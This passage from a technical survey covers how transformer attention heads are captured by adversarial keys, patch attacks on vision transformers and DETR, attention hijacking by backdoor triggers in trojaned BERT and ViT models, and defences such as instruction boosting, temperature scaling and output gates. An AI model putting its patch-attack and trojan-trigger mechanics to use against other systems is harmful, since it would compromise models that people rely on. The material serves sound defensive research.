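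The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with one 16 × 16 patch in the top-left corner. The patch covers 0.5% of a standard image and 0.17% of the larger images used by the models marked 384. Momentum averages the search direction over several steps and does not target attention.

| Model | No patch | Ordinary search | With momentum | With momentum and attention objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
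| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

ResNet50, a convolutional network without attention, kept 49.0% with momentum, though a patch in the centre might have hurt it more.

The attention objective clearly matters for ViT-B-384. In the DeiT models, momentum accounts for most of the additional drop, so those results are weaker evidence about captured weights. Large singular values in a model's matrices don't by themselves explain its vulnerability, since DeiT-B resisted better than ViT-B although its singular values were larger in all six layers listed.

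The results for DETR, an object detector that adds a transformer to a convolutional network, are better evidence of capture. Lovisotto and colleagues targeted one key among at least 625 and measured mean average precision (mAP), a detection score from 0 to 100, ignoring detections that mostly overlapped the patch. In one of four versions of DETR, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image reduced mAP from 54.4 to 31.8 with the ordinary objective and to 2.1 with the attention objective added. The attention objective alone, which does not depend on the model's answers, also reduced mAP to 2.1, so redirecting the weights in the first transformer layer was enough to make this detector miss nearly everything. The other three versions scored between 4.2 and 21.0 under the combined objective.

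### Attending to fewer keys

Deformable attention reduces computation in vision models by limiting each query to a few locations, for example four, that the model predicts from the query. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, found that patches made for ordinary attention did not work on it. A high-scoring key cannot draw attention from a query if it is outside that query's predicted locations.

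The protection disappeared once the patches were adapted to change the predicted locations as well as the weights. Patches covering less than 1% of the image then reduced average precision to 0% on COCO, a standard set of photographs. In one version, the first patch redirected attention to a second, which contained the misleading content. Attending to fewer keys therefore helps only if the attacker cannot influence which keys are selected.

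*STRAP-ViT* (2026) still explains patch attacks on vision transformers by the attention weight that the patch draws to its own token. Its defence separates out certain tokens and applies random transformations to them.

### Bounding the scores

Cosine attention rescales every query and key to length 1 and multiplies their dot product by a constant τ, so every score lies between −τ and τ. Nair's result halves part of an earlier bound on the Lipschitz constant of cosine attention.

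In the running example with τ = 6, the relevant key already has the highest possible score. One adversarial key can at best equal it, leaving each with 22% of the weight, but ten adversarial keys can together take 74%. The cap on scores also limits how far the relevant key can stand out, which makes the head more exposed to dilution. A τ large enough to overcome dilution in a long context is also large enough for one key to capture the head whenever the relevant key scores well below the cap.

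Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. Lengthening a key in the direction of the queries then stops raising its score once the key has passed them, because its distance from them grows. They also used the same matrix for queries and keys, and proved that the resulting attention has a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens.

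Because queries and keys share a matrix, each token's query equals its own key, so the distance between them is zero and the token gives itself the highest possible score. No other key can get more weight than the token's own, so none can get more than half. A single adversarial key therefore cannot capture the head completely, but a single relevant key is also limited to half the weight. Ten adversarial keys could still take up to 10/11 of the weight. Kim and colleagues used the design in invertible networks and a character-level language model. Their theory bounds how fast its output can change but does not cover how well it resists a patch.

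### Training against concentrated attention

In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) observed that most tokens in a vision model attend to the same few others, and that noise in the image can change which ones. They penalised similar attention patterns across queries during training and added a layer that averages neighbouring tokens before attention. In a model that was already unusually robust, the two changes together lowered the error on corrupted images from 46.1 to 43.7 and raised ordinary accuracy from 83.9% to 84.3%. Corruptions such as noise and blur do not target a particular key, so the result is only weak evidence about adversarial keys.

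*PatchGuard* (2025), which presents a method for finding anomalies in images, argues that attention spread over more tokens is harder to attack. It sorted medical images into five groups by how widely the last layer spread its attention, and the groups with wider attention were less vulnerable. The groups may also have differed in other ways.

Spreading attention evenly can make a head easier to capture. If all 1,000 keys score 0, the weights are even, but a new key needs a score of only 6.9 to take half the weight, compared with 7.25 in the running example. For a given average score, the capture threshold is lowest when the weights are even. Spreading attention therefore helps only if training also limits the score an attacker can reach, or if later layers rely less on any one head.

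Yudin and colleagues trained ViT-B with a penalty on the sensitivity of the softmax, which pushes each head towards either very concentrated or very even weights. Against an attack that changes every pixel by up to 4/255 of the brightness range, the penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, from 13.1% to 18.9%. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1% to 88.8%. Against a stronger attack with changes half as large, it raised accuracy only from 2.1% to 3.6%. A variant that allowed more even weights kept accuracy on unaltered images at 91.1% but helped less against attacks. These gains are modest, and the attacks tested differ from a patch, which changes a few pixels completely.

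Tighter limits on the whole network may help more. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), a network with a Lipschitz bound of 15 resisted adversarial attacks better than one with a bound of 7,619, although both had 45% accuracy on unaltered inputs. The experiment used a network without attention layers, so it supports the principle but doesn't test whether tighter limits stop a key from capturing a head.

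### Triggers that capture heads in trojaned models

A trojaned model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, and then gives an answer an attacker chose. The attacker creates this behaviour by adding the trigger to some training examples and changing their labels. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) looked for heads in which most tokens gave their largest weight to the same token, and checked whether adding the trigger moved this focus to the trigger. Among models that judged film reviews, 86% of the trojaned ones had at least one head whose focus moved from a separator or punctuation mark to the trigger, compared with 1% of clean ones.

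Separators and punctuation marks often serve as attention sinks. BERT's separator has a short value vector, so a head that attends mostly to it adds little to the output. A trigger that scores higher than the separator can therefore make a nearly idle head contribute to the answer. On average, the trojaned models had 47 heads that focused on separators or punctuation, and the trigger captured 14 of them. The captured heads were in the last few layers.

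*Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to vision models. A head counted as captured if most tokens had their largest attention weight on the trigger.

| Model and dataset | Trojaned models with captured heads | Clean models with captured heads | Captured heads per trojaned model | Captured heads per clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB reviews | 92% | 8% | 13.2 | 0.2 |
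| BERT, Yelp reviews | 92% | 3% | 16.6 | 0.05 |
| BERT, SST-2 reviews | 75% | 10% | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| ViT, MNIST digits | 96% | 64% | 21.8 | 2.1 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 photographs | 99% | 18% | 8.0 | 0.2 |

Switching off the captured heads sharply reduced the trigger's success in both kinds of model, so these heads helped cause the wrong answers. The vision models kept almost all their accuracy on clean images, while the BERT models lost some accuracy on clean text.

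These measurements require knowing the trigger. Both papers also present detectors for models whose trigger is unknown, and report better results than earlier methods. Such detectors could raise false alarms on clean models. In 64% of clean MNIST models, a mark on a handwritten digit drew most tokens' attention, perhaps because the background is plain. Only the number of captured heads clearly separated clean models from backdoored ones.

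Ordinary text can attract attention too. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) put the answer-relevant part of a text in capitals and the rest in lower case. Attention to the capitalised part rose in every language model tested that answered without a separate reasoning phase, but accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A detector that flagged every passage with unusually high attention weight would therefore also flag harmless emphasis.

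### Boosting attention to instructions

Another defense is to raise the scores of the keys the model should use. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant B to the score of every instruction token in all heads and layers, which multiplies the exponentials of those scores by e^B. The paper also cites work that uses attention to detect attacks and work that manipulates attention to get past safeguards.

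Suppose the relevant key in the running example belongs to an instruction, and an adversarial key has a score at the threshold of 7.25. Adding B = 2 to the relevant score has the following effect.

| Share of the weight | Without the boost | With B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction key | 14% | 55% |
| Adversarial key | 50% | 26% |
| The other 999 keys | 36% | 19% |

The capture threshold rises by 1.04, from 7.25 to 8.29, which is about half the boost B. If instructions receive a share p of the weight before the attack, the threshold rises by log(p e^B + 1 − p). The increase is close to B when p is near 1 and close to zero when p is near 0. Guardieiro and colleagues derive the same factor in a simplified model that treats instructions and other text as competing logical rules.

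They tested the prediction on a small network trained to apply such rules, adding text that made it ignore the rules. With a larger B, the added text had to appear more times before the network failed. Accuracy without the added text fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% when B rose from 0 to 2.5.

As the last row of the table shows, the boost also takes weight from harmless context that the model may need. Other methods limit the boost in different ways. PASTA lowers the scores of all other tokens in selected heads, which requires finding suitable heads first. SpotLight adjusts the boost for each query, aiming to give the instruction a minimum share of the weight, which can leave too little for other tokens. On 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B, Guardieiro and colleagues' constant boost matched or outperformed PASTA, SpotLight and plain instructions. Adding a constant to the scores of articles and punctuation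 had no such effect in Dangal and Shakya's tests, so the result depends on which tokens are boosted.

The method works only if the system can identify which tokens are its own instructions. If an attacker's text falls inside the marked span, its scores rise by the same B.

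## Sharpening the weights as the context grows

The margin a relevant key needs grows like log n, where n is the number of keys, so the simplest remedy for dilution is to multiply every score by a factor that rises with n. This lowers the temperature as n grows, since multiplying the scores by f is the same as setting T = 1/f.

The table extends the earlier dilution table with the factor log n / log 100. The margins are those before scaling.

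| Keys | Factor | Relevant weight at margin 6, unscaled | At margin 6, scaled | At margin 4, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 29% | 89% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 3.9% | 94% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 0.04% | 98.5% | 14% |

Multiplying the scores by c log n turns a margin of m into c m log n, so each irrelevant key's exponential is n^(−cm) times the relevant key's. About n such keys add up to n^(1−cm) times the relevant key's exponential. This total shrinks with n if m is greater than 1/c and grows if m is smaller. Here 1/c is log 100, or about 4.6, so a relevant key with a margin of 6 gains weight as the context grows, while one with a margin of 4 slowly loses it.

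Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, proved that with attention scores multiplied by log n, a transformer can tell whether a string begins with a 1 at any desired level of confidence, for strings of any length. In machine translation, they found that this scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped when they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

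### Learning the factor during training

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, looked for the best shape of the factor by experiment. A model with 162 million parameters had a separate learned number for each context length from 1 to 1,024. After training on about 52 billion tokens, these numbers closely followed a straight line in log n. Scalable-Softmax therefore gives key i, with score s_i, the weight

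a_i = exp(c log(n) s_i) / (exp(c log(n) s_1) + … + exp(c log(n) s_n)),

where each head learns its own c. In a model with a causal mask, n is the number of tokens up to the current one, so the factor rises along the text. A program only has to multiply each query by c log n, and the 12-layer test model needed just 144 extra parameters. A head can still average broadly, because its weights even out in long contexts if all its scores lie within 1/c of one another.

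Nakanishi trained models with and without Scalable-Softmax on about 419 billion tokens, in sequences of 1,024. Scalable-Softmax lowered the training loss by only about 0.008. To test longer texts, Nakanishi then increased the base of the rotary position encoding 50-fold, without further training. The base sets how fast queries and keys rotate with position. Scalable-Softmax kept the loss low up to about 10 times the training length. The model using it also retrieved a seven-digit number from texts of that length with reasonable accuracy, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. At 8,000 tokens, even the standard model's best attention head gave the number almost no weight.

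This comparison probably overstates how much sharpening helps against dilution. The change in position encoding also hurt the standard model on short texts, where there were no extra keys, so some of the gap comes from how much that change affects each model.

The variants help to show which part of the formula matters:

- Fixing c at 1 barely changed the loss, since the query matrix can absorb any constant factor, but it made retrieval noticeably worse.
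- Using c log n + b, with a learned constant b, gave the lowest training loss but worse results on long texts. A likely reason is that log n varies little over most of a 1,024-token text, so training hardly determines how much of the factor should grow.
- Switching to Scalable-Softmax for the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps brought the loss on long texts close to that of the full method, but retrieval stayed far behind.
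- Switching after pretraining improved retrieval somewhat less and raised the loss on short texts.

In the last variant, Nakanishi set c to 0.168, which makes the factor average 1 during training. The factor is 0.39 for 10 keys and 1.5 for 8,000. It therefore flattens the weights in short contexts, which probably explains the higher loss there.

Qu and colleagues multiply each entry of the query by two learned factors, one that is a function of log n and one, between 0 and 2, that depends on the query itself. This version kept accuracy at 100% in their classification test, where Scalable-Softmax lost accuracy at the largest sizes. Both factors are more flexible than c log n, so the test does not show which one accounts for the higher accuracy.

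### Adding a factor to a trained model

A factor of 1 within the training length leaves a trained model's behaviour on short texts unchanged. The 2023 Qwen models follow this principle. As Hayase and Karakida describe the rule, it multiplies the scores by

max(1, log n / log n_train),

where n_train is the training length. The correction is mild. For a model trained on 8,192 tokens, the factor at 32,768 is 1.15. A key with a margin of 6 among 8,192 others at score 0 has 4.7% of the weight. Among 32,768 it would have 1.2% without the factor and has 3.0% with it. The rule preserves a weight of about half, which requires a margin of 9 at the training length, but it cannot fully protect a key with a smaller margin.

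*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) likewise adds logarithmic scaling to a trained model only after position 8,192. HypeNet, a model that combines attention with layers that need less computation, uses a factor that starts at 1 and grows with the logarithm of the position. In a retrieval test in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), HypeNet without scaling did poorly on texts longer than those in training. A constant factor of 1.5 helped, and the growing factor helped most.

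YaRN, a method for extending the context of models with rotary position encoding, combines a temperature with a change in how positions are encoded. It slows the rotations that would otherwise reach angles the model has never seen, and leaves the fast ones alone so that the model can still tell nearby tokens apart. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, recommend the temperature

1 / √T = 0.1 log r + 1,

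where r is the extended length divided by the training length. They fitted this formula to the temperatures that gave the lowest perplexity in four LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, and found that it also suited Llama 2. The software multiplies both queries and keys by 1/√T, so the scores grow by the square. For a 16-fold extension, that is a factor of 1.63. The multiplication happens once, in the stored table of rotations, and adds no computation afterwards.

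The following perplexities are for LLaMA 7B with its 2,048-token training context extended 16-fold. "Positions only" means the same change in position encoding without the temperature.

| Text length | Positions only, no fine-tuning | With temperature, no fine-tuning | Positions only, fine-tuned | With temperature, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 6.04 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.19 |
| 8,192 | above 10 | 4.18 | 3.62 | 3.30 |
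| 16,384 | above 10 | 3.66 | 3.12 | 3.09 |
| 32,768 | above 10 | 3.45 | 2.81 | 2.77 |

The temperature makes a large difference without fine-tuning but mostly a small one after 400 steps of fine-tuning, presumably because the model learns to adjust its own scores. It also helps at 2,048 tokens, where there are no more keys than in training, so some of the benefit must come from repairing the effects of the new position encoding. Peng and colleagues also found that the best temperature was about the same at every position in a text, whereas a correction for dilution alone would be weaker near the beginning.

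A constant temperature raises perplexity on short texts. At 2,048 tokens, the unmodified model had a perplexity of 4.05, while YaRN without fine-tuning had 4.61. Peng and colleagues avoid this increase by recalculating r from the current length, which restores 4.05 on short texts and keeps 3.45 at 32,768 tokens. The software must then store the keys before rotating them, since the rotations change whenever r does.

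A single factor for the whole model may also be too crude. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) reports that attention entropy rose steadily with length only in the first two layers. Later layers may therefore need less correction, or none.

A more recent use is in speculative decoding, where a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Park, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *SharpDraft*, noticed that as the text grew, the large model accepted fewer proposals and the draft model's 32 highest-scoring keys received a smaller share of its attention weight. SharpDraft multiplies the draft model's queries by 1 + log(q) / 5, capped at 1.65, where q is the number of competing keys divided by a reference number.

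With one type of draft model, this raised the speed for Qwen3-8B from 1.49 to 2.68 times that of ordinary generation, and for Llama-3.1-8B from 2.42 to 2.97 times. With two other types, the gains for Qwen3-8B were smaller, from 2.92 to 3.19 and from 2.58 to 2.73. None of this required training. However, a badly sharpened head does less harm in speculative decoding than it might elsewhere, because the large model rejects bad proposals, so the head slows generation without reducing accuracy.

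### Setting the temperature from the weights

All these rules depend on the length of the text, but two heads with the same number of keys can have very different weights. Veličković and colleagues proposed adaptive temperature, which first computes the ordinary weights and their entropy H, then applies the softmax again with

1 / T = −1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴.

The method leaves the scores unchanged when the formula would flatten the weights. Veličković and colleagues derived the formula from cases in which their small network, trained to find the largest item in a set, gave the highest score to the wrong item. For each case, they found the temperature that maximised the right item's weight, then fitted a curve to those temperatures.

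In the running example with 1,000 keys, the entropy H is 5.52. The published formula gives a factor of 1.8, which raises the relevant key's weight from 28.8% to 98.2%. With 10,000 keys, H is 9.0 and the formula gives a negative number, so the method does nothing. The formula exceeds 1 only when H is between about 0.9 and 5.9, so the method doesn't help where dilution is most severe. The upper limit corresponds to equal weights over about 380 keys.

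On the task it was designed for, adaptive temperature raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on sets of 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on sets of 16,384. The gains were statistically significant but small. Sharper weights cannot help much when the wrong item has the highest score, as often happens in large sets whose top items are nearly equal.

The same formula worked poorly when Veličković and colleagues added it to Gemma 2B for CLRS-Text, a benchmark in which models carry out 30 algorithms in text form. Numbers in this benchmark often span several tokens, and a head attending to such a number must spread its weight over all of them. When they also used adaptive temperature during fine-tuning, the model did better on nearly all the algorithms than one fine-tuned with ordinary softmax. The exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort, which take up much of the context window. Veličković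 and colleagues call the method ad hoc.

### How fast the factor should grow

Chen and colleagues derived the log n rate from a model in which every token is a unit vector that serves as its own query, key and value. The dot product of any two different tokens is ρ, a number between 0 and 1. With a factor of γ log n, a token's score with itself exceeds its score with any other token by γ(1 − ρ) log n. The margin for half the weight is about log n, so the behaviour changes abruptly at γ = 1 / (1 − ρ), in what physicists call a phase transition:

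- Below this value, the weights become even as n grows. Every token receives the same average, and a single layer without a residual connection makes all tokens point in the same direction.
- Above it, each token attends only to itself, and the layer returns its input unchanged.
- At exactly this value, each token gives itself half the weight. If ρ is 0.5, the similarity between tokens rises to 0.8, so they mix without becoming identical.

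A residual connection keeps the tokens from merging completely in the first case. Chen and colleagues also proved that the log n rate holds when the dot products vary within fixed limits. But each token's favoured key is always its own, so the model describes how much tokens mix and is of little use for studying how attention finds a relevant key elsewhere.

Hayase and Karakida's rule, which depends on how many keys score close to the top one, explains why other models give other rates.

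| Arrangement of the competing scores | Required growth of the factor | Method with this growth |
|---|---|---|
| All at a fixed distance below the top | log n | Scalable-Softmax, Qwen's rule |
| Normally distributed, so the top score pulls away from the average like √(log n) | √(log n) | Scale-invariant attention |
| A few rivals whose distance from the top shrinks like 1/(log n)² | (log n)² | YaRN, for very large extensions |

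The rule provably gives the boundary for any set of scores without an exact tie at the top. If the factor grows more slowly, the difference between the two largest weights shrinks to zero. If it grows faster, all the weight concentrates on one key. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the largest weight in a typical row was about 18% at half the boundary factor, 42% at the boundary and 63% at 1.5 times the boundary factor.

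Practical extensions do not reach YaRN's limiting exponent of 2. In a 16-fold extension from 2,048 tokens, log n grows by a factor of 1.36 and YaRN multiplies the scores by 1.63, which is 1.36 to the power of 1.6. Slower growth can also work well beyond the training length. *Scale-invariant Attention* reports that a model with 162 million parameters generalised to at least 16 times its training length.

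Hayase and Karakida first tested their theory by raising Qwen's factor to different powers and measuring the perplexity of Qwen-7B-Chat on books and scientific papers. Beyond the training length of 8,192 tokens, the best powers were between 2 and 2.5, while Qwen's own rule uses 1. At 32,768 tokens, the best power was 2, which increases the factor from 1.15 to 1.33. They also stretched the position encoding in this test, so part of the best factor may compensate for that, as with YaRN.

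For the second check, Hayase and Karakida repeated Nakanishi's experiment with a GPT model of 124 million parameters and fitted the learned factors to a power of log n. The best power was 0.4 to 0.5, or 0.35 to 0.46 in a second fit to six context lengths. Nakanishi's straight line included a constant, which can make a logarithm resemble a lower power over a short range, so Nakanishi's results and theirs disagree less than the exponents suggest. When they left out contexts shorter than 200 tokens, the power rose to 0.48 on one dataset and 0.62 on the other. A 1,024-token experiment therefore cannot establish the rate for long contexts.

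Individual rows show why the two models differ. In a representative row from Qwen with 32,768 keys, about four keys, including the top one, scored within 0.33 of the top score, which puts the boundary at a factor of 4.2. In a row from the small GPT with 1,024 keys, about six scored within 1.09 of the top, which puts it at 1.6.

The factor sometimes has to grow faster than any power of log n. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* treats keys as random points on a sphere in d dimensions and proves that the factor must grow like n^(2/(d−1)). More keys mean more near matches to the query, and the softmax must become sharp enough to separate them. Ten times as many keys require a factor only 8% larger in 64 dimensions, but 67% larger in 10. Because the required growth depends on d, no single function of the length can be right for every head.

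### What sharper weights cost

Multiplying the scores never changes their order, so if a wrong key scores highest, its weight increases too. Suppose one of the 999 irrelevant keys in the running example scores 7, while the relevant key scores 6 and the others score 0.

| Factor | Weight of the relevant key | Weight of the wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 44% |
| 1.25 | 20% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 80% |
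| 2 | 12% | 88% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% |

A little sharpening helps the relevant key because it takes weight from the 998 weak competitors. Above a factor of about 1.25, the relevant key loses more weight to the wrong key than it gains from the rest. Sharpening also helps an adversarial key. In the original running example, a factor of 1.5 lowers the score an adversarial key needs to get half the weight from 7.25 to 6.08, just above the relevant key's score of 6.

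Sharper weights also change the gradients that reach the scores during training. A weight a responds to its own score at the rate a(1 − a) / T, which peaks at 1 / (4T) when a is one half. The peak is 0.25 at temperature 1 and 0.75 with a factor of 3. The region around the peak narrows as the temperature falls. Moving a key from 12% to 88% of the weight takes 4 units of score at temperature 1, but only 1.3 with a factor of 3. At a million keys in the first table, the relevant key is already outside that region, with 98.5% of the weight and a rate of 0.04. Lower temperatures therefore make training more abrupt near the tipping point and slower everywhere else.

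Scaling leaves every weight above zero. With a million keys and a factor of 3, each irrelevant key still has about 0.0000015% of the weight, and together they have 1.5%. Some methods combine length-dependent scaling with a sparse normaliser to remove this leftover weight. Scaling also does not help a head that has nothing relevant to attend to. If all keys score the same, the weights stay equal at any temperature, and if the scores differ by chance, a larger factor concentrates the weight on an arbitrary key.

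## Letting a head attend to nothing

Changing the temperature leaves the attention weights summing to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still needs an attention sink to stay idle. Designers can let a head stay idle more directly by adding a term to the softmax denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than one, or by multiplying the head's output by a learned factor, called an output gate.

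### An extra term in the denominator

Miller proposed the simplest version in 2023, which adds 1 to the denominator. A more general version adds e^b, where b is a number that each head learns:

a_i = exp(s_i) / (e^b + exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n)).

Setting b = 0 gives Miller's version. The extra term has the same effect as adding a key with score b and value zero, so no real token has to serve as the sink. If Z is the sum of exponentials over the real keys, their weights add up to Z / (Z + e^b).

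| Context | Total weight, softmax | Total weight, b = 0 | Total weight, b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 keys, all scoring −10 | 1 | 0.043 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 keys, all scoring −10 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 keys, all scoring 0 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| Running example (one key at 6, 999 at 0) | 1 | 0.999 | 0.96 |

When 1,000 keys all score −10, the softmax weights still sum to 1, while adding 1 to the denominator cuts the total to 0.043. When the keys all score 0, the added 1 changes almost nothing, although again no key stands out. The head must therefore learn clearly negative scores for irrelevant keys, or a large b, where e^b is the added term. If all n keys have the same score, their total weight falls below one half only when that score is below b − log n. With b = 0, this threshold is −6.9 for 1,000 keys and −13.8 for a million, so a fixed term, like a sink with a fixed score, protects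 the output only up to a certain length.

With the extra term, raising every score by the same amount changes the weights, because b does not change. A head could therefore use the key bias, which is redundant in ordinary attention, to lower its total weight for some queries and raise it for others.

The term also makes an idle head harder to capture. If 1,000 keys all score −10, an adversarial key needs a score of only −3.1 to take half the softmax weight. The added 1 raises that threshold to 0.04. In the running example, where the head is active, it raises the threshold by less than 0.001.

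### Denominator terms in released models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models in which each head has a learned term, b, meant to let it ignore every token. The larger model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so this adds only 2,304 parameters. Its layers alternate between a 128-token window and the full context of up to 131,072 tokens. If irrelevant keys scored the same in both kinds of layer, b would have to be 6.9 higher in a full-context layer to keep their total attention weight the same at the maximum length. Learned terms can differ between layers in this way, unlike a constant 1, but they don't adjust as a text grows.

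DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, uses the same formula in two models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, and notes that it lets a head's total weight fall close to zero. Two other features of these models may make the term especially useful. They merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries, so the first token soon has no entry of its own. Each merged entry also serves as both key and value, after a step that rescales it to a standard length. An ordinary sink combines a key that matches most queries with a short value, which is difficult when the two are the same vector. (It's not impossible, since the output matrix can still shrink a value that points in a particular direction.)

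The evidence for a learned term is weaker than its adoption suggests. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* tested gpt-oss-style terms in a pilot model with 10.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active for each token. In some heads the term absorbed most of the weight that would have gone to a sink, but in several others it received little and the first token remained the sink. The term did not consistently improve perplexity on four sets of AI agent tasks, so MiniMax left it out of the final design.

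In Gu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a spare key with a value of zero took over the sink. The score of that key depends on the query, whereas the learned term is the same for every query. The first token's score also varies with the query, so it can give more control to a head that must be idle for some tokens and active for others. That may be why some heads kept the first token as a sink, though MiniMax did not test this explanation.

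### A gate on the output

An output gate leaves the softmax alone and scales what comes out of it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, write the gated output as

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W).

Y is the head's output, W is a learned matrix, and X is the vector of the token the head is updating, after the usual normalisation. The sigmoid σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns each entry of XW into a factor between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. An elementwise gate has a separate factor for each entry of Y, and a headwise gate has one factor for the whole head.

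The extra denominator term is also a kind of gate. It keeps the keys' relative weights the same and multiplies the softmax output by Z / (Z + e^b), which equals σ(log Z − b). This factor depends on the scores, so it rises when a key matches the query well, but also when many poor matches add up. The factor in Qiu and colleagues' gate depends only on the current token's vector. If XW is −3, that factor is 0.047 whether the context has a thousand keys or a million.

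The drawback is that the gate does not depend on whether the head has found a match. For example, the head in Gemma 7B that reads apostrophes is in the first layer, where a token's vector contains nothing about the previous token. An output gate there could not open specifically after an apostrophe. At best, it could open for tokens that often follow one, such as "s" or "t". In later layers, the vector also contains information from earlier tokens, which the gate can use.

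### Where to put the gate

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants, using models with 15 billion parameters (2.5 billion active) and 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows results for the larger model after training on 400 billion tokens. The first three rows have no gate. The added query heads and experts (alternative feed-forward blocks) show how much the model gains from extra parameters alone. All gates are elementwise unless marked otherwise.

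| Change | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| 48 query heads per layer instead of 32 | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.5% |
| Four more experts | 400 million | 5.964 | 58.8% |
| Gate on queries | 201 million | 5.981 | 58.7% |
| Gate on keys | 25 million | 6.016 | 59.2% |
| Gate on values | 25 million | 5.820 | 59.2% |
| Gate on each head's output | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.8% |
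| Gate on each head's output, headwise | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.1% |
| Gate after the output matrix | 100 million | 6.017 | 59.4% |

Gating each head's output reduces perplexity the most, and a headwise gate achieves nearly nine tenths of that reduction with under 1% of the added parameters. Gates on the queries or keys help very little; they change the scores, but the weights still sum to one.

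The next table shows what different gates did to the sink in the same experiments. The largest activation is an average over layers.

| Gate | Average factor | Weight on the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Output, elementwise | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Output, headwise | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
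| Values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Output, same factors for every token | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Output, factors limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

These results support the view that sinks act as no-ops. The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current token, and the gate can close. A gate shared by all heads cannot silence one head while another is active. A gate on the values depends on the token that the head reads, so it scales that token's value equally for every later query. The gate in the last row can at most halve a head's output, and the sink is almost as strong as without a gate. The value gate also cut the largest activation by 88% but left much of the sink in place, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks can exist without massive activations.

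### Benefits beyond removing the sink

Much of the improvement in prediction has little to do with sinks. The gate limited to 0.5–1 gave nearly half of the best gate's reduction in perplexity, even though the sink remained.

Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to non-linearity. A head's value matrix and its part of the output matrix act as one matrix of limited rank when nothing non-linear separates them, which restricts the changes the head can make. A gate separates them only if it is applied before the output matrix, either to the values or to the head's output. To test this explanation, they removed the gate and only rescaled each head's output to a standard length. This lowered perplexity to 5.847, about two thirds of the gate's improvement, with almost no new parameters.

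Gates also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the maximum learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008 raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without a gate, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with one. On a longer run at 0.008, the ungated model failed to train, while the gated one reached a perplexity of 7.08. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. The gates added less than 2% to the running time.

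The largest reported difference is on long texts. Qiu and colleagues took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens, and used YaRN to extend their context length to 128,000. The table gives the models' scores on RULER, a set of retrieval and related tasks.

| Text length | No gate, before YaRN | Gate, before YaRN | No gate, after YaRN | Gate, after YaRN |
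|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

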